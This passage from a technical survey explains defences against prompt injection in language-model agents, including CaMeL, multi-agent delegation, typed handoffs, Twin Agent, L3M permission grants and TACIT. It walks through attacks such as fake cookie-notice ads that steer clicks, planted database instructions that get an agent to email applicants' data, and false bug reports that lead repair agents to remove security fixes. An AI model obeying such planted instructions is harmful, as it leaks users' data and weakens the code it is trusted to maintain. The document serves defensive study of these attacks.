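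An outsider can also have too much influence over a task that can be written as a program in advance. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and adding it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. The privileged model can write both branches in advance, but the sender decides which one runs and what the calendar entry contains. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the entry, but people who get many such requests tend to approve everything. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this problem, and that the policies take work to write and maintain.

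### What an attacker can still do

Foerster and colleagues use the term *branch steering* for an attack that makes a program take the wrong one of its planned branches. Many of their programs include a step to dismiss cookie notices, because these appear on so many websites. The researchers built an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The quarantined model mistook it for a real one and returned its position, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and asking a second model to check the first, but versions of their attacks got past both defences. They used no CaMeL security policies, since a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning on which to base a policy.

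*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) proposes accepting a quarantined model's short answer only when trusted evidence supports it, because an answer can have the right form and still be false.

False content in a summary is another danger. If a planted instruction makes the quarantined model report that a supplier has changed its bank account, CaMeL can display that claim without breaking any rule, and the owner might then make the payment herself. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks whose only result is misleading text.

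Private information can leak through *side channels*, which reveal a value without sending it. Suppose a program fetches a web page only when an account balance is above 10,000 euros. The program never sends the balance, but the website's owner learns something about it from whether the request arrives. An error that stops a program early can reveal information in the same way. CaMeL's developers demonstrated one leak through an indirect dependency and another through an error that an attacker triggers. They also discussed timing leaks, which their implementation reduces.

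Garby and colleagues identified a related gap in the interpreter, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues. Suppose a variable starts as "no" and becomes "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the line that changes the variable never runs, and the interpreter may still label the "no" as trusted even though the email determined it. They also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries a program after a policy has blocked it, because each failure reveals something about the data. Both are implementation problems, but a policy that relies on a wrong label makes the wrong decision.

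The labels can also be wrong from the start. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes in a stranger's text, the privileged model reads that text as part of the request.

### When one CaMeL agent delegates to another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, and it can fail when that agent starts another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a parent agent and two helpers, one that queried a database and one that sent emails and Slack messages. All three used CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

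The database helper returned the planted instruction as a value, and the parent's privileged model never read it. But the parent's program put the resulting summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging helper. A helper treats its parent's request as coming from its user, so the messaging helper's privileged model read the summary before writing its own program, and it added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

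Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, since untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They also prove that if parents can use what they have read when they write requests to helpers, every system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data allows some task in which that data changes an agent's plan. This is true even if each agent is secure by itself.

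Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, divides every request to a helper into a message and a set of variables. The helper's privileged model can read the message but not the variables' contents. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their capabilities when they move between agents. In the example, the parent would tell the helper to send "the provided content" to Julie and would pass the summary in a variable.

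The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several helpers and ran 949 attacks on each combination of model and defence:

| Model | Success without CaMeL | Success with CaMeL in each agent | Success with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
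| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL in the separate agents used boundary laundering. Few succeeded, but the benchmark used fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew about this weakness could target it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark can no longer be used to measure how much CaMeL would help that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still work against the model.

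The tests ran CaMeL without security policies, so the figures measure how well it protects the control flow, not the data. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered utility by an average of 3.2 percentage points more than ordinary CaMeL did. Multi-CaMeL covers only systems in which each helper has one parent. Agents that share a memory or write to each other freely would need further rules.

### Earlier checks and the first product releases

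CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call, which may be after a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a security alert and then disconnects a computer from the network, an action that needs approval. If the program contains no step for getting approval, CaMeL detects the problem only when the program tries to disconnect the computer. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a map of all the paths it could take and searches the map for violations before anything runs. It describes any violating path to the privileged model, which can then revise the program. CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops, and it leaves checks that depend on actual values to CaMeL.

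McKerchar wrote in his 2026 post for Sophos that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. He added that no version of CaMeL was ready for production use.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) qualifies the first part of that claim. On 20 May, Microsoft announced a security feature called FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. When a developer turns FIDES on, it essentially follows Willison's pattern. By default, it hides untrusted tool results behind variable names and has a quarantined model without tools process them. FIDES also labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before a tool runs. For example, an agent that has read a private file needs a person's approval before it can post a comment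 on a public page.

Unlike CaMeL, which has its main model write the whole program first, FIDES has its main model choose one step at a time. FIDES can therefore react to events more easily, but its model has to process the history again at every step. In Foerster and colleagues' computer-use tests, a FIDES agent used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended one, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

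Microsoft describes the feature as experimental. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the feature treats that tool's output as trusted and public. It is a component for building agents, unlike the finished products on McKerchar's list. Microsoft's release therefore doesn't contradict his statement that CaMeL itself has no production-ready version, but the Dual LLM pattern has reached a major company's toolkit.

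## Helpers that may return only numbers and choices from a list

CaMeL's privileged model never reads its helpers' answers, so it can't change its plan when a helper finds something unexpected. Jacob and colleagues at Berkeley let the privileged agent read its helper's answer if it is a number, a true-or-false value or an item from a fixed list. They call this *type-directed privilege separation*. It stopped every injection they tried in three studies. Online shopping and meeting scheduling worked as well as before, but bug fixing succeeded about a third less often because much of the information needed to fix a bug comes in sentences, which the helper can't return.

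### The permitted types

Here the quarantined agent may return only certain *types*, or kinds, of data: integers, decimals, true-or-false values and items from an *enumeration*, a list of options that the developer fixes in advance. It may not return text, which programmers call a *string*. Ordinary software checks each reply against these rules before the privileged agent receives it.

Besides numbers, this kind of helper can return only words the developer wrote in advance. In the print shop, the helper that reads the supplier's page might choose between "on sale", "discontinued", "replaced by another product" and "can't tell", and give the price as a decimal. An attacker who controls the page can make the helper return any of the four phrases and any price, but no other text. The owner could learn that the ink has been replaced, which a yes or no would not tell her, but she would have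 to look up the replacement herself.

Allowing a helper to return even one text field can let injected instructions through again. *AgentSys* (2026) describes a system whose helpers return declared fields, some of which may hold strings, and it warns that an attacker can put an instruction in a field meant for somebody's name. Adaptive attacks on those fields had some success, though it was limited. Microsoft's FIDES has an option closer to Jacob and colleagues' rule. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, it can let true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list past a policy because their influence is bounded, but the evaluation of FIDES left that option off.

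Jacob and colleagues designed their method for developers building one particular application, who can decide in advance what each helper must report. CaMeL has to handle any request a user makes, and it sometimes needs the user to approve an action, which the typed design never requires. Jacob and colleagues suggest combining the two by having CaMeL's quarantined model report problems to its privileged model using only the permitted types.

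### Reviews as pairs of integers, emails as time slots

The shopping study used WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products and 500 test instructions, each describing a product to buy. The attacker is a reviewer who wants to hurt a competitor's sales. WebShop has no customer reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o. They then added a false alert to one review of the requested product, claiming that the item was a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page.

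In the defended version, a quarantined agent turns each review into two integers, and the buying agent reads only those. If a poisoned review hijacks the quarantined agent, it can still return bad numbers for that review, but this gives the attacker about as much influence as an ordinary dishonest review.

In the calendar study, an agent arranges a meeting by email with someone who may be hostile. The researchers invented 200 people, paired them, and put a secret code in the description of every event in their calendars. The hostile correspondent asked for the whole week's calendar, and the attack succeeded if the code appeared in an email from the user's agent.

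The defended version gives the email thread to a quarantined agent that has no access to the calendar. This agent returns a list of one-hour slots chosen from a fixed set. It also writes a description of the meeting, which software keeps in a variable that the privileged agent can't read. The privileged agent compares the slots with the calendar and either books the meeting or proposes other times. A third agent writes the reply, and the privileged agent sends it only the new times. A hostile correspondent can still learn which hours are free by proposing one time after another, but that is hard to avoid in any assistant that arranges meetings.

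### How the bug-fixing agents share the work

The third study used SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and the code they concern. A repair counts if it passes the project's tests. The attack was a paragraph at the end of a bug report telling the agent to leave the bug alone and create an unrelated file.

Their first design had one agent to find the bug and another to fix it. The 2026 revision adds a planner and a judge, so that the work now goes roughly as follows:

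1. The quarantined agent reads the bug report and searches a read-only copy of the code for the fault.
2. It returns a handoff with two fields: the number of the file, counted from zero in a sorted listing of the repository, and a list of line numbers. It sends the file's number because a file path would be a string.
3. Ordinary software checks the handoff and adds settings chosen by the developer, such as the largest permitted patch and the command that runs the tests.
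4. A planner works on a clean copy of the code and drafts possible repairs.
5. A judge picks the plan that best fits the report, and returns only that plan's index in the list.
6. The privileged agent, which has never seen the report, writes the patch and runs the tests.

The judge conveys meaning without text by choosing among plans that somebody else wrote. Even if a prompt injection in the report has hijacked it, it can still only choose one of those plans. The quarantined agent may also save search results and error messages as evidence for human auditors, but the privileged agent doesn't receive them.

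In the first design, the line numbers were only advice. The privileged agent was told in its prompt to stay near the given lines, but no software enforced this, so the handoff did not restrict the agent's authority. Some bugs involve several files, and the agent did better when it treated the named file as a strong hint. A developer who wants a firm limit would have to add one.

### Why only bug fixing pays heavily

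| Study | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The gains in the first two rows are three more purchases out of 500 and one more meeting out of 100, so they are probably due to chance. Scheduling suits the method because the agent mainly needs a time, and a list of one-hour slots covers every answer the test allows.

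The shopping result is weaker evidence that two integers are enough. WebShop's tasks existed before anyone added reviews, so an agent can find the right product without reading any. Real customers read reviews for details that a pair of integers leaves out, such as that the shoes run small or the handle breaks after a month.

Bug reports often include what the user expected to happen, which is missing from the code. Suppose a user complains that invoices print the customer's surname first. The code that prints names may have no line that looks wrong. An agent that knows only that the bug is at line 88 has to guess what the user disliked. Jacob and colleagues blame the loss of utility on this missing context.

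Their first design lost more. With Claude Sonnet 4, the success rate fell from 49.7 to 14.6 per cent, so the defended agent kept less than a third of its successes, compared with about two thirds in the revision. The planner and judge probably account for some of the improvement, but the model changed too. Even 45 per cent is high when a helper can return only a few integers, given that the pair of agents in Hu and colleagues' test completed no repairs when they couldn't communicate.

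### Can a list of numbers carry an instruction?

The argument that the design is safe assumes that the permitted values can't carry an instruction and that the privileged agent reads nothing else an attacker could have written. If both assumptions are true, a planted instruction never reaches the privileged agent, however persuasive it is and whichever model the developer uses. The zeros in the table follow from the design, and the researchers measured them only as a check. A few simple, fixed injections wouldn't reveal a mistake in either assumption.

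The first premise is easy to accept for a true-or-false value or a single file number, but less obvious for a long list. Computers store letters as numbers, so a list of integers with no length limit can spell out a sentence. For an injection hidden this way to work, the privileged agent would have to notice that the numbers are text, decode them, and obey the message.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested a similar disguise by hiding instructions in characters that are invisible on the screen. Five models answered trivia questions that contained a hidden order to give a different answer. Without tools or hints, no model obeyed more than 1.1 per cent of the time. With a tool for running code but no hint, the rates were between 0 and 11 per cent. With both the tool and a hint in the prompt about the hidden text, some models obeyed 98 to 100 per cent of the time.

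The bug-fixing agent can run code, so it has the tool. An attacker who can send only numbers can't include the hint, so the attack is unlikely to work on current models. But that relies on how models behave, which restricting the types was meant to avoid. A stricter check is easy to add. Software can cap the list at, say, ten line numbers, require them to be in ascending order without repeats, and reject any past the end of the file, so that nobody can spell out a sentence letter by letter.

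Lists of choices need similar care, because the premise holds only if the developer wrote the options. If the print shop's software built its list from the product names on the supplier's page, the supplier could put any text it wanted in the list.

### Other text that reaches the privileged agent

The assumption that the privileged agent reads nothing else from an attacker is harder to meet. In the bug-fixing design, that agent reads the repository, including comments, documentation and test output. Many projects contain material from outsiders, such as contributed code, copied libraries and sample data. An instruction planted there could reach the agent even if nobody filed a bug report.

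The handoff can make this worse. An attacker might get a harmless-looking comment accepted into a file that hardly anyone opens, then submit a report that leads the quarantined agent to return that comment's line numbers. The numbers contain no instruction, but they direct the privileged agent to one. Jacob and colleagues' threat model covers text in bug reports, comments on them and descriptions of proposed changes, and treats the code itself as trusted. That assumption is reasonable for a small team that reviews every change, but not for a project that pulls in hundreds of outside packages.

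The quarantined agent gets a read-only copy for the same reason. If it could edit the files that the next agent reads, it could leave an instruction in one of them and bypass the typed channel.

Text can also become dangerous after the task is over. When the scheduling agent books a meeting, software puts the outsider's description into the calendar. The privileged agent hasn't read the description, but it has permission to read the calendar. The next time it arranges a meeting, it may load that event and bring the outsider's text into its context. The study's 100 email exchanges would not have shown this, because each successful one ended when the agent added the meeting.

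The damage would still be limited if software let the privileged scheduling agent pass only times to the agent that writes the emails. A hijacked scheduling agent could then book or refuse the wrong meetings, but couldn't quote the calendar to a stranger. Keeping outsiders' text away from the scheduling agent altogether would be better, for example by recording who wrote each event description and showing the agent only the times of events that came from outside. If a company later has an agent summarise its logs, the evidence saved for auditors needs the same treatment, as OpenClaw's memory files did.

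### A wrong answer of the right type

Even if both premises hold, a hijacked or deceived helper can return a valid file number for the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their threat model, but give the example of an agent that monitors social media and then trades shares. An attacker can mislead this agent by posting many complaints about a company.

Deception can do harm in software repair. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk in Language Model-Based Automated Program Repair*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) wrote 51 false bug reports with the help of a small open model and gave them to an undefended repair agent running Claude Sonnet 4. The agent produced the patch the attacker wanted in 46 cases. Fourteen of the reports complained that a recent security fix had broken something, and the agent removed the fix in 13 of those cases. These reports looked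 like the work of an annoyed developer. Even the best filter flagged only 24 of the 51 reports. The projects' own tests failed outright on only 7 of the 14 patches that targeted security fixes.

A typed handoff would stop some of these attacks. In ten reports, the attacker asked for test code that would leak secrets or contact an outside machine, and in fourteen the attacker tried to add insecure code. These attacks need to get the attacker's code into the patch, and a file number can't carry it. Attacks that remove a security fix could still work, because the attacker only needs the agent to look at a few particular lines and believe that something is wrong with them. The agent might find nothing wrong and leave them alone, or it might delete the check that seems to be causing trouble. Nobody has measured how often each would happen with this design.

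The planner and judge also help the attacker a little. If one of the plans is to remove the check, a judge that has read the false report may well choose it. Foerster and colleagues exploited the same weakness when they steered CaMeL's programs into the wrong approved branch. The attacker is still limited to the plans on offer, so a developer can reduce the risk by refusing any plan that reverses a security fix and having a person review the patch.

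Persistent attackers have an economic advantage. Przymus and colleagues put the cost of generating a false report at about 0.03 cents, while the agent's average repair cost 87 cents.

### Twin Agent's short hints

In July 2026, Hu and colleagues, including Jacob, tried to recover the lost utility by allowing free text again but limiting its length. Their Twin Agent design, also covered in the discussion of email assistants, relies on the observation that recent models can still be hijacked, but the injections that succeed tend to be long. A 100-character hint might therefore be long enough to describe a bug but too short to hijack the agent that reads it.

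Both agents can see the commands run so far and their results, but only the Explore Agent reads the bug report. At each step, the Explore Agent works out which command it would run next, without running it. If it judges that the Safe Agent has enough information to choose the same command, it sends nothing. Otherwise, it sends one relevant fact from the report. The idea comes from *residual coding*, a compression method that transmits only the part of a signal that the receiver can't predict.

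Such short messages can replace a long report because the Explore Agent doesn't have to decide at the start what will matter. It can wait until the Safe Agent needs a particular detail. In the bug-fixing test, which used a version of SWE-bench Lite called SWE-bench-injected, the pair matched the undefended agent. With the same model, typed handoffs lowered the success rate of Jacob and colleagues' agent by 23 points, but the comparison is only approximate because the two undefended agents had different success rates.

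Hu and colleagues also tested Twin Agent on AgentDojo, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and hints of up to 200 characters:

| Design | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Twin Agent's lead over the undefended agent is one task out of 97, as gains in the other settings made up for the loss on Slack. The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL because the researchers cut its permitted retries from ten to three to save money. With ten, its developers had reported about 35 per cent for this model, still far behind Twin Agent.

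On a further 60 tasks in customer management and finance, Twin Agent reduced successful attacks from 6 to 2 with GPT-5.2 and from 16 to 2 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The attacks were fixed and written without knowledge of Twin Agent's design.

Raising the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters helped attackers but also let the pair solve more tasks. Hu and colleagues measured utility on only 20 tasks, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. The Safe Agent's warning about hints and the detector that screens them each improved security, and they worked best together. All three safeguards depend on how models react to text, and Hu and colleagues say that Twin Agent "provides no formal guarantees".

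In one of the 11 attacks that got through in their adaptive test, the attacker claimed in a short hint that a program file was failing to load because a required string was missing from the end, and supplied the string. The hint contained no instructions. The Safe Agent looked at the file, searched the project for evidence that the string was needed, and then did what the attacker wanted. A handoff made of numbers could have sent the agent to the same file, but it would not have told the agent what to write there.

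## L3M's helpers, whose permissions cannot exceed their parent's

Having a helper return only numbers limits what it can pass to its parent if it is hijacked, but the developer still has to make sure the helper has no dangerous tools. L3M, an agent runtime from Amazon, automates part of that job by refusing any parent's request to give a helper permissions that the parent itself lacks. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), published on 30 September, describes the runtime and calculates how much a planted instruction can influence the parent. If the helper may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", the limit is about 1.58 bits per question. However, L3M doesn't require developers to restrict a helper's answers this way, and its permission check gives little protection when the parent has broad permissions.

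### How a helper gets its permissions

L3M's developers wrote it in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. They can state a property of a piece of code, write a proof, and have Lean check it.

Each agent has a *grant*, a record of what it may do, with separate entries for starting helpers, running shell commands, reaching websites, changing branches of a code repository, sending mail to other agents and so on. When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in its grant, and every operation on a file or the network needs the matching token. The list of tools given to the agent's model includes only those the agent has tokens for. A planted instruction can change what the model requests, but it can't create a token.

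A person writes the grant at the top of the tree. Below that, delegation works as follows:

1. The parent requests a helper and lists the permissions it should have.
2. L3M reads the parent's current grant from a ledger that ordinary agents can't edit.
3. L3M compares the request with that grant.
4. If the whole request lies within the grant, L3M starts the helper. If any part goes further, L3M refuses the request instead of trimming it.

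Suppose a parent is allowed to edit one project and fetch pages from two websites. It can start a helper that edits the project without network access, or one that fetches pages from just one of those sites. It can't start a helper that fetches from a third site, even if an injection causes it to try.

L3M limits model calls in the same way. A parent lends each helper some of its own allowance of calls, called *fuel*, and can't lend more than it has left. A hijacked agent therefore can't get more calls by starting more helpers.

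### What the proofs cover

L3M starts a helper only if its parent has every permission the helper would get. If the same rule holds at every level, no helper can have a permission that any of its ancestors lacks.

Lean has checked the proof for a single start. A helper's grant can also cover its parent's own repository branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list, so the simple inequality is false one level down. Eisenach and colleagues include a counterexample. For a whole tree, they instead prove that an agent's grant lies within the top grant plus its ancestors' branches and mail permissions.

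L3M strictly limits a helper to its parent's permissions only at the moment the helper starts. Grants can change later, and L3M checks a change against the grant of whichever agent makes it. If that agent is the grandparent, the helper can end up with more than its direct parent has. The theorem doesn't compare each agent with every agent above it. It also doesn't cover the case where a person gives an agent more than the top grant allows.

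The proofs also rest on assumptions about the software around them, including Linux, Git, Lean's compiler and six small C files. A separate program rejects code that tries to forge a token, but no theorem covers that program. An agent with a permission named *wild* can run shell commands outside any sandbox, where the argument doesn't apply. Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of individual checks and argue informally that the checks work together, but they don't claim a theorem about the safety of a whole session.

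Even so, the comparison of grants has an advantage over Twin Agent's warnings and detector, which depend on how models react to text. The comparison only checks one record against another, so the wording of an email cannot change its result.

### Why a broad parent gets little from the rule

The rule caps a helper's permissions at its parent's, which may be far more than the task needs. If the print shop's assistant can send mail, open files and make payments, a helper with all three permissions passes L3M's check, even if it only has to read a supplier's page, which requires none of them. The rule stops a hijacked helper from starting another with more permissions than its own, but the damage the helper itself can do is reduced only if the parent requests fewer permissions for it than the parent has.

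Because a helper can't start with a permission its parent lacks, the parent must also hold every permission its helpers will need. A parent with one helper for private files and another for the web must have access to both. If it then reads a free-text report from the web helper, it has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. A person could avoid this by setting up the two agents separately, each with its own top-level grant.

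A helper with few permissions may still be able to reach a more privileged parent by mail. By default, an L3M agent can write to any of its ancestors, and the body of a letter is free text.

In L3M, a second model reviews risky actions, and a person decides if the two models can't agree. But L3M exempts actions that it can undo and actions whose reach is limited by a token. The second exemption covers fetching a page from a permitted site and pushing code to a permitted repository, so an agent that may push code can push an attacker's code without review. Eisenach and colleagues accept that a hijacked agent can do anything its grant allows. They also note that L3M lets a person give one agent both a project's source code and access to any website.

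### A reader with three possible answers

To protect a parent with useful permissions, Eisenach and colleagues keep the untrusted text away from it. Their example is an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. One page contains an instruction to push code to the project's main branch. The sorting agent doesn't open the page. It calls a small program that works as follows:

1. The program fetches the page.
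2. It starts a fresh helper whose grant includes no project files, no branches and no network access.
3. It gives the helper the page and asks whether the report describes a regression in the parser, meaning a new fault in the code that interprets input.
4. It turns the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply counts as "unclear", and so does a crash or a timeout.
5. It returns that word to the sorting agent, and L3M discards the helper.

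Even if an injection takes over the helper completely, it can control only which of the three words the helper returns. The sorting agent can read that word and change its plan based on it, which CaMeL's privileged model can't do with its helpers' answers.

The helper's permissions must also exclude mail, or the helper could write to the sorting agent directly. Logs are another way around the restriction. L3M keeps an agent's log after discarding the agent, and a parent can read the logs of its descendants. If the sorting agent checked a log to find out why a report came back as "unclear", it could read the planted instruction in full.

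Eisenach and colleagues warn that the pattern fails if the sorting agent also fetches the page itself. This could easily happen by accident. The program runs with the sorting agent's permissions, so the agent must have a token for the website, and that token also works with the ordinary web-fetching tool. Fetching from a permitted site needs no review, so nobody would have to approve the fetch. Removing that tool from the sorting agent's list would be safer than telling the agent not to use it.

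The answer can also be false. Eisenach and colleagues write that "a wrong no is still wrong". An attacker who wants to keep exploiting a bug might try to delay its repair by adding a comment to the public report that makes the helper answer "no".

### Where the 1.58 bits come from

A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so an answer chosen from three possibilities carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

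The limit applies to everything the sorting agent does afterwards. Let *X* be the text of the page, *A* the one-word answer and *B* the agent's later behaviour. If the page can affect the agent only through the answer, then

*I*(*X*; *B*) ≤ *H*(*A*) ≤ log₂ 3.

*I* is mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another, and *H* is entropy, the average information in the answer. The first step uses the *data-processing inequality*, the rule that processing a message can't add information about its source. The second holds because entropy is highest when all the answers are equally likely. If 90 per cent of ordinary reports produced "no" and the rest were split evenly between the other two words, each answer would carry only 0.57 bits on average. A designer can't rely on the lower figure, because a hijacked helper can choose any of the three words.

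The bound assumes that the sorting agent learns nothing except the word. If a hijacked helper can also choose when to answer, and the sorting agent can distinguish ten different delays, the three words and ten delays give 30 possible outcomes. The limit then rises to log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. A visible error message would add more outcomes, so the program turns every failure into "unclear". Fuel might also be a signal if the parent can see how many model calls the helper used. A developer could have the program return every answer after a fixed time and deduct a fixed amount of fuel for it.

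The limit grows with each question. After *n* answers there are at most 3ⁿ possible sequences, so the answers carry at most *n* × log₂ 3 bits, even if each question depends on the previous answers. Ten answers carry at most 15.8 bits, and a hundred carry at most 158.

An attacker controls one answer for each report they wrote, so someone who wrote all hundred controls the full 158 bits. If the agent keeps asking about the same report, its author gains more influence with each answer. With enough questions, the agent could reconstruct a sentence from the page, as a player works out a hidden word by asking yes-or-no questions. A developer can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance and limiting how many the agent may ask about each report.

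### The bug-fixing handoff in bits

The same calculation shows how much wider Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing handoff is. Its revised form contains one of 52 bug categories, one of three repair scopes and a list of code regions. Each region has a file number, one of eight roles, a first line and a last line. Jacob and colleagues limit the list to a small number of regions but don't say how many, so this calculation assumes five, in a project with 1,000 files of 2,000 lines each.

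| Part of the handoff | Calculation | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Bug category | log₂ 52 | 5.7 bits |
| Repair scope | log₂ 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One code region | log₂ 1,000 + log₂ 8 + 2 × log₂ 2,000 | 34.9 bits |
| Five code regions | 5 × 34.9 | 174.5 bits |
| Whole handoff | 5.7 + 1.6 + 174.5 | about 182 bits |

The total is roughly 180 bits, equivalent to 115 answers from the three-word reader. The estimate depends mainly on the number of regions, and with ten regions it would be about 356 bits. Requiring the last line to come after the first would reduce the total by only about one bit per region. The quarantined judge's choice among three repair plans adds another 1.6 bits.

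For comparison, a 100-character hint in Twin Agent can carry about 657 bits if it uses the 95 printable characters of basic English text. That is less than four times the capacity of the handoff, yet Hu and colleagues' hints sometimes carried successful attacks, while a handoff of this kind cannot hold a written instruction.

Bits count the different messages an attacker could send, regardless of what they mean to the recipient. The command `rm -rf *`, which deletes the contents of a folder, has eight characters and needs at most 53 bits. An agent that receives it in a text field might run it, whereas the same 53 bits in the handoff could only select a category or point to places in the code. A low bit count therefore doesn't guarantee safety if the channel accepts text or if one of the permitted answers triggers something dangerous. The count is more useful for comparing versions of the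 same channel, such as a handoff with five regions and one with ten.

### A private agent and a web researcher

The same reasoning can limit how much private data gets out. Eisenach and colleagues describe a project with private source code and experiment logs. One agent can read the project but has no network access, while a second agent, the researcher, can use the web but has no access to the project. They communicate only by mail. The first agent might ask for recent work on a method for training models, and the researcher would read some papers and send back a summary.

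Let *S* be the private data, *M* the message from the private agent, and *E* everything the researcher sends to the outside world. If the researcher can learn about *S* only from *M*, and *M* always has a length of *k* bytes, then

*I*(*S*; *E*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M*) ≤ *H*(*M*) ≤ 8*k* bits,

because a byte has eight bits. (The full version also accounts for public information that both agents may have.) The researcher could make a million web requests without revealing more about the project than the message contained.

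Software must pad short messages to a fixed length, because a varying length would be a signal. The bound also has to count or exclude anything else the researcher can observe, such as shared files and the timing of the mail. If the private agent sends several messages, their limits add up.

With *k* = 200, one message can leak at most 1,600 bits (200 bytes). That is a tiny part of a project with megabytes of code, but more than enough for a 40-character password, which takes up only 40 bytes. The limit protects a whole code base from theft much better than it protects a short secret, so passwords and access keys should stay out of the private agent's reach.

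This limit also doesn't protect the private agent from the researcher's reply. The reply is free text from an agent that reads web pages, so it may contain a planted instruction. If the private agent follows that instruction, the attacker can choose what goes into the next outgoing message, and the private agent can also damage the code it is allowed to edit. Restricting the reply to a few fixed choices would reduce that risk, but the researcher would be much less useful because it couldn't describe what it found.

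L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the information in these messages. Eisenach and colleagues outline a future version that would label private data and count how much of each kind an agent reads and sends. In one variant, the web agent offers a list of options and the private agent returns the number of its choice. With 256 options, each reply could leak at most 8 bits, however much private data the agent had read. This works only if the web agent already understands the options, since any private data used to write them would count too.

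### The evidence from testing

Eisenach and colleagues report no injection test of L3M as a whole or of the two patterns built on it. Such a test would add little to the proof that L3M compares grants correctly, but it would be more informative about what the proofs leave out, such as whether a sorting agent keeps using its three-word reader over a long session or opens the page itself.

Their only benchmark measures utility. They ran 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each, and used Claude Opus 5 in every configuration:

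| Configuration | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |

Removing the shell reduced L3M's successes by about a third. The gap between L3M with a shell and Claude Code probably has more to do with the software than with the restrictions, since Eisenach and colleagues hadn't yet tuned L3M's prompts or tools. The benchmark doesn't measure how many useful bug reports a sorting agent would miss if it received only one word about each.

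### Permissions that a compiler checks

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a system named TACIT. The agent writes each action as a short program in the language Scala 3. Before the program runs, the compiler checks which permissions it uses and rejects it if the agent lacks any of them. An agent could give a sub-agent some of its own permissions, and the compiler would limit the sub-agent's code to those permissions. Odersky and colleagues leave a full test with several agents to future work.

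TACIT can also restrict what code does with data after reading it. An L3M agent that is allowed to read a secret key can copy it into a file that it is allowed to publish. TACIT puts the key in a wrapper, and only code that can't write files, use the network or cause any other outside effect can process the contents. TACIT accepts a program that calculates the key's length, but rejects one that also writes the key to an ordinary file. Timing can still leak information, as it can in L3M.

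Unlike L3M's developers, Odersky and colleagues tested injections, running all 120 combinations of 12 tasks and 10 injections on two models. Neither model leaked a secret when the secrets were in wrappers. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because without wrappers Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked nothing and MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in only three trials. The difference was clearer when the user directly asked for secrets or impersonated someone with authority. Without wrappers, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 of 11 trials and MiniMax in 8, while neither leaked any with wrappers.

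They also ran AgentDojo's standard attacks on two other models. One of 1,926 attempts counted as a success. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review that recommended another. TACIT allows public reviews to reach the user, so the compiler accepted the program.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers shows that compiler checks alone don't keep a helper's permissions narrow. In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a running program call a model and run the code that the model writes, which may call a model again. Each nested call can use every permission available at that point in the program. If a helper reads a web page at a point where the program can also send data, the helper's code can send data too, unless the programmer has withheld that permission.

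## ServiceNow and the weak agent that could enlist a stronger one

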